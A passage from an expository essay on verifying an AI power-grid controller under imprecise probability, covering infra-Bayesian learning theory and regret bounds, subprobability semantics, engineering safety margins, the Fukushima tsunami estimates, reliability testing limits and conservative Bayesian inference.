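A model must also account for what the operators observe, which is difficult when parts of the model contain unknown choices. *noDice* (Gürtler and Kaminski, 2026) presents a rival language whose unknown choices have no names. In its main example, a vehicle crosses a runway while a plane approaches. At each step, the vehicle moves forward with a probability of either 50% or 75%, and nobody knows which. An imperfect sensor places it before the runway, then on it, then past it. Given these readings, the probability that the vehicle is still on the runway is at most about 3.6%. The language allows the unknown choice to differ at each time and place, which suits a driver who reacts to events but would be too cautious for a fixed unknown, such as the vehicle's weight.

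Gürtler and Kaminski also show that one can't find a model's worst case by combining the worst cases of its parts. In their example, adapted here to the grid, a fair coin picks one of two situations. In the first, harm occurs with probability 0.75. The second contains one of two devices, A or B, and nobody knows which. With device A, a safety check passes half the time, and harm then occurs half the time. With device B, both figures are 5%. Within the second situation, device A is worse. But if no check has failed, the overall probability of harm is about 67% with A and 72% with B. This is because device B nearly always fails its check, so if no check has failed, the grid is probably in the first, more dangerous situation. A verifier therefore has to consider the whole model to identify the worst choice.

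Even without unknown choices, joining parts can give the wrong answer if probabilities are rescaled too early. Suppose windy and still evenings are equally likely, and an alarm stays silent on every windy evening but on only 10% of still ones. If the alarm is silent, the chance that the evening is windy is 0.5/0.55, or about 91%. Now suppose someone combines the alarm and the observation of silence into one component, and rescales its probabilities to add up to 1 for each kind of weather. Rescaling removes the information that silence is rare on still evenings, so joining the component to the weather model gives 50%. The title of *Normalized Probabilistic Semantics is Not Associative* (2025) refers to this dependence on how the parts are grouped.

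### What subprobabilities add

The remedy is to use *subprobabilities*, which may add up to less than 1, and rescale only at the end. In the alarm example, silence has a weight of 0.5 with wind and 0.05 without, and the missing 0.45 is the weight of evenings when the alarm sounded. Subprobabilities can also represent calculations that never finish. *Abstract Compilation as Abstraction of Operator Semantics, applied to Cost Analysis* (2026) notes that these do not contribute to the final weight.

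A verifier should not rescale in that case. Suppose a simulation of the grid ends in a blackout with weight 0.004, ends without one with weight 0.986, and never finishes with weight 0.01. If the unfinished runs could have ended either way, the risk of a blackout is between 0.004 and 0.014. The controller meets the limit of 0.006 only if at least 80% of the unfinished runs, by weight, would have ended without a blackout. That may not be true, because a run may well get stuck when the grid enters a state that the simulation's equations can't handle.

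*Combining nondeterminism, probability, and termination* (Mio, Sarkis and Vignudelli, 2020) defines a monad that covers all three. It uses convex sets of subprobability distributions in which moving weight from any outcome to "never finishes" gives another member of the set. Dalrymple proposed building on this monad, and noted that infra-Bayesian researchers had independently found much the same structure while working on AI safety.

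The additional property allows all the weight to go to "never finishes", so the lower probability of every outcome is zero. Such a set can show that a blackout has a probability of at most 0.006, but not that the lights stay on with a probability of at least 0.994. The blackout bound covers only runs that finish, so engineers who want to count unfinished runs as failures have to make "no result" an explicit outcome.

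No published language yet meets all of Dalrymple's requirements. The 2020 monad does not satisfy rule 1. Liell-Cock and Staton's theory does, but it covers only finite lists of outcomes and only programs with a limited number of unknown choices. Dalrymple wanted models whose states could vary continuously and even have infinitely many dimensions, as demand curves do.

### The list of outcomes

All these languages also depend on the modeller to specify what could happen. An Imp program for the urn begins by declaring that a ball is red, green or blue, and an unknown choice can only select among those colours. The compiler catches a name that two parts share by mistake, but it accepts a model of the grid that has no variable for household batteries.

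Using subprobabilities to leave some weight unassigned for events nobody has thought of would only bring back the allowance ε. Dalrymple's thesis requires teams of people to audit each world model before anyone relies on a proof about it. The names make part of that audit easier by showing which unknowns the modeller has treated as the same. But a reader needs knowledge of the grid from outside the program to notice that batteries are missing.

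## Infra-Bayesianism: learning when no hypothesis is exactly true

*Infra-Bayesianism* is a theory of learning and decision whose hypotheses restrict some features of the world and leave the rest open. One hypothesis about the grid might be "At every winter peak, the chance of too weak a response to the tariff is at most 0.3." This could be true even if nobody knows the exact chance, why it changes from one evening to the next, or how many households own batteries. An infra-Bayesian agent assumes the worst about whatever a hypothesis leaves open.

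According to the podcast AXRP (2021), Vanessa Kosoy developed the theory with Alex Appel, who posts online as Diffractor. Their *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* starts from the failure of realisability in a world too complex for the learner to compute. Such a world can still have simple properties. In a long string of bits, for example, every other bit might be 0 while the rest follow no pattern anyone could compute. They cite an earlier result showing that a forecaster with a list of such properties eventually makes predictions consistent with every one that holds.

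The engineers who allowed only fixed rates of 0.3 and 0.8 for a dangerous condition on the grid became almost certain of a false rate. If they had used the single hypothesis that the chance at every peak is somewhere between 0.3 and 0.8, it would have been true when the rate was 0.5 and would have stayed true if the rate had drifted within that range. The theory's guarantees still require a true hypothesis, but that hypothesis no longer has to be a complete description.

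*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* (2023) shows how badly an ordinary learner can do when all its hypotheses are false. In one example, action A is always better than action B, and every hypothesis treats successive observations as independent. The learner takes action B as long as the observations alternate perfectly between 0 and 1, then switches permanently to A. If the observations were independent, the pattern would soon break, so this learner loses very little under any of its hypotheses. But if the observations always alternate, it takes the worse action forever. Adding a partial hypothesis that allows any sequence of observations would rule this learner out. Action A is still better under that hypothesis, so a learner that does well under it has to take A most of the time, whatever it observes.

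### Affine measures and two kinds of mixture

A Bayesian scores a plan by its expected reward E_μ[f], where μ is a probability distribution over possible histories and f gives the reward for each history. Infra-Bayesianism replaces the distribution with an *affine measure*, or a-measure. This is a pair (λμ, b), and it gives the plan the score

a(f) = λ E_μ[f] + b.

Before the agent observes anything, the scale λ can be 1 and the offset b can be 0, which makes the score an ordinary expected value. After an observation, λ records how probable that observation was under μ, and b records the reward the agent expected from the histories it has now ruled out.

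An *infradistribution* is a set of a-measures, and the agent uses the lowest score that any member gives:

E̲[f] = inf { a(f) : a in Ψ }.

The full theory adds some technical conditions and allows measures with negative parts, which appear only in intermediate steps. A credal set is the special case in which every scale is 1 and every offset is 0.

Aryal and colleagues describe two ways to combine infradistributions. A *classical mixture* gives each one a weight, takes one a-measure from each, and averages them:

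w₁Ψ₁ + w₂Ψ₂ = { w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ : a₁ in Ψ₁, a₂ in Ψ₂ }.

A *Knightian mixture* puts all the a-measures into one set without weights.

Suppose the grid's engineers have two partial hypotheses about the tariff. If customers are cooperative, the chance of too weak a response is between 0.1 and 0.2. If they are stubborn, it is between 0.3 and 0.4. The highest blackout risk is 0.004 under the first hypothesis and 0.008 under the second. A classical mixture that gives the cooperative hypothesis a weight of 0.75 has a worst-case risk of

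0.75 × 0.004 + 0.25 × 0.008 = 0.005,

so the controller meets the limit of 0.006. In a Knightian mixture the worst case is 0.008, and the controller fails.

An agent can therefore have a prior over partial hypotheses, learn which of them fit the data, and still assume the worst about what each one doesn't specify. The theory leaves the engineers to decide which kinds of ignorance should get weights, and here their decision determines whether the controller passes.

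### Updating without abandoning the plan

Updating each distribution in a credal set separately can make an agent abandon a plan that its own decision rule recommended. Diffractor and Vanessa illustrate this with an agent that sees a fair coin land, says "heads" or "tails", and gets a reward that depends on which of two worlds it is in. In the COPY world, it gets 1 for saying what the coin shows and 0 otherwise. In the REVERSE HEADS world, it gets 0.5 if the coin shows tails, whatever it says, but if the coin shows heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". The agent assigns no probabilities to the two worlds.

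Saying "tails" when the coin shows tails helps in COPY and does no harm in REVERSE HEADS, so only two plans are worth comparing:

| Plan | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Say what the coin shows | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Maximin recommends always saying "tails". If the coin lands heads, separate updating keeps both worlds in the set, because heads had a probability of one half in each. Saying "heads" then earns 1 in COPY and 0 in REVERSE HEADS, while saying "tails" earns 0 and 1. The two answers now look equally good under maximin, although "tails" was clearly better before the flip.

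The infra-Bayesian update first removes the histories in which the coin landed tails, without scaling the rest back up, so each world keeps a weight of 0.5. It then adds the expected reward from the removed histories to the offset. The agent would have said "tails" there, which would have earned 1 in COPY and 0.5 in REVERSE HEADS. Each of these had a probability of one half, so the offsets are 0.5 and 0.25. The scores are

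"heads": min { 0.5 × 1 + 0.5, 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 } = 0.25,

"tails": min { 0.5 × 0 + 0.5, 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 } = 0.5.

These are the worst cases in the table, so the agent keeps to its plan. A final step rescales the scores so that a constant reward of 0 scores 0 and a constant reward of 1 scores 1. Here that means subtracting 0.25 and dividing by 0.5, which gives 0 for "heads" and 0.5 for "tails" and leaves their order unchanged.

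The scale reflects how well each distribution predicted the observation. If one distribution gave the observation a probability of 0.5 and another gave it 0.01, the infra-Bayesian update keeps this fifty-to-one ratio, which updating each distribution separately would discard.

The same rule removes the inconsistency in the transformer monitor example, where the engineers planned to keep the transformer but wanted to replace it once either lamp lit. Suppose the fault lamp lights, and the engineers also count the expected cost of the case where the sound lamp would have lit and they would have kept the transformer. Keeping it then has an expected cost of $2 million, whatever the chance that an installer swapped the lamps. Replacing it has an expected cost of $0.78 million if that chance is 0.1, but $6.22 million if it is 0.9. Under maximin, the engineers therefore keep the transformer, as planned,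 and no longer have a reason to pay to avoid seeing the lamps.

However, the engineers then leave a possibly faulty transformer in place partly because of losses they would have faced if the other lamp had lit. This will seem odd to anyone who thinks a decision should depend only on what can still happen. A Bayesian does not face this issue, because with a single distribution the offset adds the same amount to every option and cannot change the choice.

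The update also depends on the agent's goals, since the offset is an amount of reward. Two agents with the same initial beliefs and the same evidence can end up with different infradistributions if their reward functions differ. Updating by Bayes' rule doesn't depend on goals, which makes the resulting beliefs easier to audit. To check an infra-Bayesian controller's beliefs about the grid after a month of operation, an auditor would also need to know its reward function and what it would have done in situations that never arose.

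### What the theorems guarantee

An agent can keep to its plan without learning anything useful, so the theory also needs results about learning. The clearest ones concern *robust bandits*, the later name for the problem that Kosoy studied, in which an adversary picks each outcome's distribution from the chosen option's unknown credal set. If H(x) is the true credal set for option x, and r(x, y) is the reward for outcome y, the agent's regret after N rounds is

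N × max over x of [ min over P in H(x) of E_P[r(x, y)] ] − E[total reward],

when the adversary does its worst. The comparison is with someone who knows the true credal sets but not what the adversary will choose. Ordinary adversarial bandit theory compares the agent with the best single option in hindsight, which is a harder standard.

One of Kosoy's examples is a city that adjusts its traffic lights every day. People in one neighbourhood drive to the beach or the cinema. Their expected number of trips is constant but unknown, while the split between the two destinations changes unpredictably with the weather, the films and the lights themselves. Another road crosses both routes. Suppose each crossing has a 60-second cycle, and the neighbourhood and the crossing road have equal expected traffic. The city then gets the shortest guaranteed total wait by giving the neighbourhood's drivers 40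 seconds of red at both crossings. When both crossings have the same timing, the split doesn't affect the total wait, so the city has to learn how much traffic there is but doesn't have to predict where people will go.

Kosoy proves that the regret over N rounds grows at most like √N, apart from logarithmic factors, so the average regret per round shrinks at least about as fast as 1/√N. The bound grows with the number of dimensions needed to describe the hypotheses, and it gets worse when a hypothesis's constraints run nearly parallel to the edge of the set of possible outcomes. The algorithm keeps a set of hypotheses that fit the data, finds the one with the highest guaranteed reward, and plays the best option under that hypothesis until it can use the results to narrow the set. Kosoy left the amount of computation this takes for later study.

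The theorem requires each hypothesis to consist of equations, such as "the expected number of trips is 0.6". Kosoy reports that simple cases where each hypothesis is an inequality on the expected reward often have poor regret bounds. Most of the safety claims engineers would want to make are inequalities, such as "the chance of a weak response is at most 0.3".

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) allows each model to assign any closed convex set of distributions to each option, so several models can be true at once. For instance, one model might cap the chance of a weak response at 0.3 under every tariff, while another caps it at 0.1 under a mild one. An agent with low regret against every model on its list earns, on average, at least about as much as the best guarantee from any true model.

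Appel and Kosoy's theory predicts which lists of models an agent can learn. It uses a number called the *decision-estimation coefficient*, which measures how much reward the agent could lose under models that it cannot easily distinguish from its current estimate. If this number shrinks quickly enough as the estimate improves, and good estimates are possible, average regret tends to zero at a useful rate. Appel and Kosoy get the estimates from an imaginary betting market. Each model has a bettor who profits if the model is true and the market's odds conflict with it. Another bettor, a pessimist, profits if the market overestimates the reward. The rules conserve the bettors' total wealth, so no bettor can keep winning, which limits the market's errors.

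Appel and Kosoy apply the theory to robust Markov decision processes like the cold-spell model, except that the agent starts without knowing the ranges. With S states, A actions and T episodes of H steps each, regret grows roughly like H√(S³AT). The previous best bound grew like T to the power 2/3. Cutting the average regret per episode to a tenth took about 1,000 times as many episodes under the old bound, but takes about 100 times as many under the new one. The algorithm is not computationally efficient, and they leave open whether an efficient one can match its √T growth.

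*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives a fast algorithm for a special case. The options are points in one ball and the outcomes are points in another, and either ball may have many dimensions. The reward is linear, and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations that connect the chosen option to the expected outcome. Computing time grows polynomially with the size of the problem and the number of rounds, T. Regret grows like √T apart from logarithmic factors, and no algorithm can do substantially better. Kosoy and Pathak's first method had a regret bound that grew like T to the power 2/3, and OpenAI's GPT 6 Astra improved it to √T.

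The learner represents its knowledge as an ellipsoid of the combinations of options and average outcomes it considers possible. It picks the option with the best worst-case reward, according to a score that penalises outcomes far outside the ellipsoid. It repeats that option until the average outcome conflicts strongly enough with the ellipsoid, then stretches the ellipsoid to fit. The ellipsoid can change only a logarithmic number of times, so the learner soon spends most rounds on options whose results it can predict well enough.

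Small extensions of this case are *NP-hard*, which means that no known algorithm solves every instance quickly and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The problem becomes NP-hard, for example, if the outcomes form a simplex, the shape made by all probability distributions over a finite list. A grid model with many discrete outcomes would have that shape. In most of the hard cases, even an agent that knew the true hypothesis could not quickly find the best option. Kosoy and Pathak also give an example in which planning is easy but learning is hard.

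When there are only a few options, such as three possible tariffs, a standard adversarial bandit algorithm already gives low regret, as Kosoy and Pathak note. The new theorems matter when there are too many options to try separately.

*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* described the general guarantees for infra-Bayesian learners as "pretty weak", but considered the theory a plausible step towards better ones. Later theorems are stronger, but they suit frequent, moderate losses better than rare disasters. Suppose the grid's reward is 1 for a winter without a blackout and 0 otherwise, and the regret over T winters is at most √T. The average blackout risk per winter could then exceed the best guaranteed risk by as much as 1/√T, which falls to 0.001 only after a million winters.

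### The first implementation

Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first proof-of-concept infra-Bayesian learning agent. It handles bandits and similar problems with finitely many outcomes and no state carried over between rounds. An infradistribution usually has infinitely many members, but only its corner points can determine the worst case, so the program stores just those. With a single a-measure, the agent behaved identically to a Bayesian agent with the same prior in four two-armed bandits, as the theory requires.

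In Aryal and colleagues' interval experiment, arm 1 pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown and possibly hostile mechanism picks new probabilities in every round. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls arm 2, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. It stays with arm 2 even if arm 1 pays more for a long time, because the mechanism could be luring it into switching. Each Bayesian agent in the comparison was certain of one extreme combination of probabilities, and some of these priors favour arm 1. They acknowledge that a uniform prior over the ranges would also pick arm 2. The experiment therefore shows that a Bayesian's choice depends on the prior, but not that a sensible Bayesian would choose badly.

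In their trap bandit, the agent has to learn which of two arms pays 1 with probability 0.7 and which pays 1 with probability 0.3. The world is either safe or risky, and in a risky world the better-paying arm also has a small chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns probabilities to which arm pays more, but has Knightian uncertainty about whether the world is safe. The Bayesian agents assign a probability to that too. In the table, a "greedy" agent always pulls the arm with the highest expected reward.

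| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4.0% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian, prior 99% risky | 4.0% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian, prior 1% risky | 65.0% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian, prior 1% risky | 1.5% | 0.4 |

In mostly risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian with the right prior and far better than one with a badly wrong prior. Thompson sampling, a common method that draws a model at random from the posterior and acts on it, barely helped the Bayesian with the wrong prior, which still had a catastrophe in 64.5% of runs. In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution led it to keep avoiding the better arm, so its median regret was about 100 times that of the greedy Bayesian.

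Aryal and colleagues report no results for a Bayesian agent with a middling prior, which would have been the most informative comparison. Their regret figures are consistent with a 1% chance of catastrophe per pull and runs of 100 pulls. With those values, a Bayesian agent that knows which arm gives more reward would avoid that arm because of the trap if it put the probability of a risky world above 4%. An agent that started at 50% would therefore probably have avoided the trap nearly as well as the infra-Bayesian agent. The wrong prior of 1% was below that threshold and was off by a factor of 99.

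The experiment supports using Knightian uncertainty when a designer can't rule out a prior that is badly overconfident about safety. It doesn't show that worst-case reasoning beats a cautious prior. If 1% of worlds are actually risky, always pulling the better-paying arm would have an average regret of about 10 per run, compared with about 40 for always avoiding it. With these payoffs, always avoiding that arm has lower average regret only when more than 4% of worlds are risky.

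### How cautious the agent has to be

An agent that assumes the worst could become paralysed, since almost any situation carries some remote risk of disaster. A reader of Diffractor and Vanessa's introduction gave the example of someone playing a bandit game while a meteor might come through the ceiling at any moment. A player with full Knightian uncertainty about the meteor may give up on the game and say goodbyes instead, because those keep their value even if the meteor hits.

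The reply was that the agent can instead handle the meteor by giving 95% probability to the hypothesis that the game works normally and 5% to the hypothesis that anything could happen. Under the second hypothesis, the worst case is death whatever the agent does, so it lowers every action's score equally and doesn't affect the choice. It matters only if some precaution, such as phoning one's parents, is useful in that case and has little downside otherwise.

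This is a good answer for an agent that has to choose, but it is less useful to a verifier. If the grid's engineers gave a weight of 5% to the hypothesis that anything could happen, the worst case under that hypothesis would be a blackout with any controller. That would add 0.05 to every controller's upper bound, so the controllers' ranking would stay the same and all of them would fail the limit of 0.006. A weight of 0.1% would add 0.001. The weight is again the allowance ε for unlisted causes, and infra-Bayesianism gives no better basis for choosing it.

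### Mistakes during learning

An agent has to try actions to learn, and some mistakes are permanent. Suppose that in one world action A leads to the best possible reward forever and action B to the worst, and that in another world the reverse is true. If the agent's first choice is final, no method of learning can do well in both. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* calls such irreversible actions *traps*, and notes that neither classical nor infra-Bayesian theory has a good account of how to handle them. The theorems on robust bandits avoid traps because the agent starts afresh in every round or episode.

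Defenders of infra-Bayesianism usually reply, correctly, that traps are a separate problem, which Bayesian learners face too. But infra-Bayesian learning is less cautious than the phrase "worst case" suggests. Kosoy's algorithm is pessimistic about what a hypothesis leaves open and optimistic about which hypothesis is true. If an old power line is safe and would save the most money under one hypothesis that still fits the data, the algorithm will use the line to find out. In the trap bandit, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret in mostly risky worlds equals the regret from pulling the trapped arm once. The agent was learning which arm had the higher reward, and 4% of runs had a catastrophe.

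A grid operator could use such a learner to choose among tariffs whose worst results are tolerable, and use a separate program to block any action that might cause a blackout. That program would need its own safety guarantee.

### When even the partial hypotheses are false

Appel and Kosoy describe their assumption about the environment as much weaker and more realistic than ordinary realisability, but the regret bounds still apply only if at least one model on the list is true. The claim "a blackout can happen only after a transformer failure" doesn't restrict how customers behave, but it is false because battery surges can also cause blackouts. An agent whose models all include that claim has no regret guarantee.

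The engineers can lower the risk that their hypothesis is false by claiming less. A hypothesis that puts no limits on the grid is certain to be true, but it guarantees nothing about blackouts. To get a useful bound without assuming how many batteries there are, they would need to assume some limit on what the batteries can do, such as a cap on how much power they can draw at once. Once they had thought of batteries, they might get that limit from the capacity of household connections, without predicting who will buy a battery or when it will charge.

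The theorems also assume that the agent sees the outcome of every round and knows the reward for each possible outcome. Low regret therefore does not protect against harms that the reward leaves out.

Work on prototypes has barely begun. Aryal and colleagues' program has no continuous states, large sets of hypotheses or neural networks. They say that extending it to decisions with several steps is partly under way. The published version can't yet handle even the three-day cold spell, which has three states and two possible actions.

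## Engineering practice for hazards that cannot be quantified

Engineers built bridges, ships and power stations long before anyone had a theory of imprecise probability. They often had no good numbers for what could go wrong, and they knew their lists of hazards were incomplete. Some of the methods they developed can be used without knowing a hazard's probability, and a few can work even against hazards nobody has thought of.

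### Safety factors and layered defences

A *safety factor* is the ratio of the load a structure can bear to the largest load its designers expect. A bridge with a safety factor of 2 can carry twice that load. A *safety margin* adds a fixed amount, such as a minimum distance between aircraft. In *probabilistic risk assessment*, engineers list the events that could start an accident, trace what else would have to fail, and multiply the probabilities along each path. They then add the results, so the total leaves out any path they did not list.

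Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, lists five sources of failure that safety factors are meant to cover: higher loads than expected, worse materials than expected, an imperfect theory of how the structure fails, unknown ways of failing, and human error. Engineers can often describe loads and materials with probabilities, although the data rarely determine the probabilities of extreme values. For example, two standard distributions may fit the same strength tests equally well but give very different probabilities that a beam will be very weak. The other three sources are errors in the engineers' theory or in how they apply it. Hansson finds it difficult to see how a calculation could accurately correct for the possibility that it is itself wrong.

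A safety margin can protect against causes that nobody has listed because it absorbs an effect, up to a certain size, whatever the cause. Suppose a region's peak demand is 1,000 megawatts and the grid can carry 1,250. If 40,000 household batteries all start charging during the peak at 5 kilowatts each, they add 200 megawatts, and the grid can still carry the load even if nobody has modelled batteries. With 60,000 batteries, the extra 300 megawatts would make it fail. Spare capacity also doesn't prevent unstable voltage, which needs its own margin.

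Safety margins are harder to apply to software. A beam that holds ten tonnes will also hold nine, but a program that works at 1,000 and 1,100 megawatts may fail at 1,037. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that software usually lacks this continuity and that its failures come from particular combinations of events rather than from too much measurable stress. Engineers can't make an AI controller's code twice as strong as it needs to be, but they can put margins around the controller, for example by limiting how much power it can switch at once.

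Engineers can also arrange several barriers so that each still works if the one before it fails. Hansson's example is Sweden's plan for nuclear waste, which puts the waste in copper canisters, surrounds them with clay and buries them deep in rock. The full series of barriers would be unnecessary by the usual standards of probabilistic risk assessment, but the clay may still hold the waste if the copper fails for a reason nobody foresaw.

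Hansson also imagines a shipbuilder with a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship. A risk assessment finds that lifeboats would cost over a billion dollars per life saved. Hansson thinks a good engineer should install them anyway, because the calculation may be wrong and leaving them out could then be disastrous.

A Bayesian can also justify lifeboats using probabilities, because the calculated risk of sinking leaves out the chance that the assessment is wrong. Suppose the assessment puts the risk at one in a billion, but there is one chance in a thousand that it contains a serious error, in which case the ship has a 1% chance of sinking. The overall risk is then about one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the calculated figure. The one-in-a-thousand and 1% figures are guesses, but even if both were ten times too high, the risk would still be far above one in a billion.

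Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, conclude that the two approaches are complementary. Probabilistic assessment is useful for setting priorities and comparing safety measures, while safety factors deal with dangers that cannot be given a meaningful probability. This seems right for the grid too. Engineers could use the blackout model to decide whether a second transformer would help more than another reserve station, and still keep more spare capacity than the model predicts they will need.

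### The Fukushima tsunami estimate

On 11 March 2011, a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station in Japan and caused severe damage to three reactor cores. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015) traces the history of the plant's tsunami estimates. The table gives heights above the local reference sea level.

| Year | Basis | Height |
| --- | --- | --- |
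| 1966 | Water level at a nearby port after the 1960 Chilean earthquake | 3.1 m |
| 2002 | Simulations of earthquakes in recognised source areas | 5.7 m |
| 2008 | Trial calculation with a large earthquake off Fukushima | Up to 10.2 m at the shore and 15.7 m on the site |
| 2009 | The 2002 method with newer data on tides and the seabed | 6.1 m |
| 2011 | The actual tsunami | About 15.5 m on the site |

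The ground around the four worst-affected units at Fukushima Daiichi was 10 metres above the reference level, more than three times the original estimate of tsunami height. That estimate was based on records covering only a few hundred years, so the margin was less generous than it looked. According to the IAEA, a conservative assessment would consider extreme events that recur about every 10,000 years.

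In 2002, the plant's operator, TEPCO, ran 145 simulations that varied features such as the position and angle of the fault. None included an earthquake in the deep-sea trench directly off Fukushima, because there was no record of a large one there. Testing wider ranges for the earthquake sources already in the simulations could not have made up for this omission.

This hazard had been identified before the accident, however. A government research body had concluded in 2002 that an earthquake of magnitude 8.2 could happen anywhere along the trench, and TEPCO's own trial calculation in 2008 gave a flood height close to the actual one. The National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014) reports the company's reasons for not acting at once: it had no record of such an earthquake off Fukushima, official bodies did not recognise a source there, and it wanted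 more research.

TEPCO also presented a probabilistic analysis in 2006. It put the frequency of a tsunami above 10 metres at between one in 100,000 and one in a million per year, though the company did not treat this as the real frequency. According to the National Research Council, there had been indications since 2001 that large tsunamis might strike Japan's east coast every 800 to 1,100 years. A probability was not enough, because its value depended on which earthquakes the analysts considered possible.

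A larger margin kept the main site of the Onagawa nuclear plant, further north, from flooding in 2011. The original tsunami estimate for the plant was only 2 to 3 metres, but its builders put the main site at 14.8 metres, and the tsunami reached about 13 metres there. The original estimate did not show that 10 metres would be too low or that 14.8 would be enough.

Fukushima's layers of protection also shared a weakness. The earthquake cut the plant's outside power, and the tsunami then flooded the emergency generators, batteries, pumps and switching equipment. Several backups provide much less protection when they share a basement that can flood. The National Research Council notes that TEPCO could have raised some of this equipment or sealed the buildings without rebuilding the harbour, though these measures might not have been enough.

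### The limits of testing

Testing can reveal failures that nobody predicted, but it can't feasibly show that they are extremely rare. If a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance that it runs for t hours without failing is e^(−λt). This falls to 5% when λt = ln 20, or about 3. So after t failure-free hours, one can be 95% confident that the rate is below

3/t.

By the statistical *rule of three*, showing that a system fails less than once in a billion hours takes about 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 342,000 years. Showing that the grid meets its limit of 0.006 per winter would take about 500 winters without a blackout.

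Littlewood and Strigini note that even a failure rate of one in a billion per hour would give a fleet of 1,000 aircraft about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. Each aircraft has many critical systems, so the chance that at least one of them fails is higher.

Testing more copies of a system at once shortens the wait for a failure, but the wait can still be impractically long. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. The expected wait for a single failure is 114,155 years with ten copies running continuously, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

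They also examined whether engineers could fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement in reliability. They fitted a trend to data from six programs and calculated how long it would take to find the last bug before the trend reached the required reliability. The estimates ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years, because bugs show up more and more rarely as earlier ones are fixed.

Butler and Finelli identify an exception for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. If a system makes one decision a day and a test of each decision takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a failure is only 1.32 years. A controller that sets one tariff each evening is slow enough, but customers can't respond to thousands of tariffs an hour. Engineers would have to simulate the customers, and the test results would then depend on the world model.

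The rule of three applies to any system, understood or not, provided that the test cases are random samples from the conditions of use. Worden (2026) therefore goes too far in *AI and World Models* by arguing that, because no tractable theory explains how a neural network works, passing a test is no evidence of how the network will handle any other case. But Worden's warning is relevant when the conditions of use change, since past results then give no assurance about the new cases.

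Bayesian reasoning still requires data. Littlewood and Strigini show that an observer who starts with a standard prior for complete ignorance, and then sees t hours without failure, should give even odds that the system will last another t hours. After 1,000 failure-free hours, this gives about a 0.1% chance of surviving the next million. A much more confident conclusion requires strong prior beliefs, which themselves need evidence.

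### Conservative Bayesian inference

Engineers usually know something before testing begins, such as how well similar systems performed, but seldom enough to specify a whole prior distribution. In *conservative Bayesian inference*, they state a few beliefs and then find the worst prior consistent with them. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains that when the data on self-driving cars contain few or no failures, the conclusion is very sensitive to the details of the prior, so inventing those details could be dangerous.

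Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, give a worked case that would suit an emergency switch on the grid. An expert is 99% sure that the switch fails on fewer than 1 in 2,000 demands, a probability of 0.0005, and will say nothing more. The worst prior puts the 99% exactly at 0.0005 and the other 1% on a switch that always fails. The chance of failure on the next demand is then

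0.99 × 0.0005 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.010495.

This is about 20 times the figure in the expert's claim, because the 1% doubt dominates the result.

Now suppose the switch works on 50 test demands. This rules out a switch that always fails, so that prior is no longer the worst. The worst prior now puts the 1% on a failure probability of about 0.02, which is low enough for the switch to pass 50 tests fairly often but high enough to raise the overall chance of failure. The bound on that chance falls to 0.000573. More tests bring the bound closer to 0.0005 but never below it, because the expert has said nothing about smaller values.

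An expert who thinks the switch might have no faults at all can justify a tighter bound. After 1,000 successful demands, the original beliefs give a bound of about 0.000504, but adding a 50% prior probability that the switch is fault-free reduces it to about 0.00019. Bishop and colleagues think experts may find it easier to judge whether a simple design is completely right than whether a complicated one has an extremely small failure rate. That is plausible for an emergency switch, but less so for a large neural network.

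The worst prior also depends on the claim. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) warns that using the worst prior for one claim to assess another leads to unjustified optimism. For example, the prior that gave 0.000573 after 50 tests gives a 60.4% chance of surviving 1,000 further demands, but the true worst case for that claim is 60.1%. The error is small here, but it overstates reliability, which a safety claim should not do. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako, 2025) derives the correct worst cases for future operation without failure.

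*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes applying these bounds to gradual deployment through "confidence bootstrapping", which ties each stage to a lower bound on the chance of operating without failure over a limited future period. A company might start with a few cars, to limit the harm while the evidence is weakest, then add more as safe driving raises the bound.

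Software updates complicate this because the miles already driven were with the old version. Some methods carry over the earlier evidence by assuming the update is an improvement. But a bad fix can make a program much worse, so that assumption needs its own support. All these methods also assume that past and future demands are comparable, and using the worst-case prior doesn't protect against a change in the operating environment.

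### ISO 21448 and the operational design domain

A car's automation can cause an accident even when nothing is broken. Rueß and Burton mention manhole covers that produce false radar reflections, which might make a car brake for an obstacle that isn't there. The international road-vehicle standard ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers such hazards. It classifies driving scenarios as known or unknown, and as hazardous or not.

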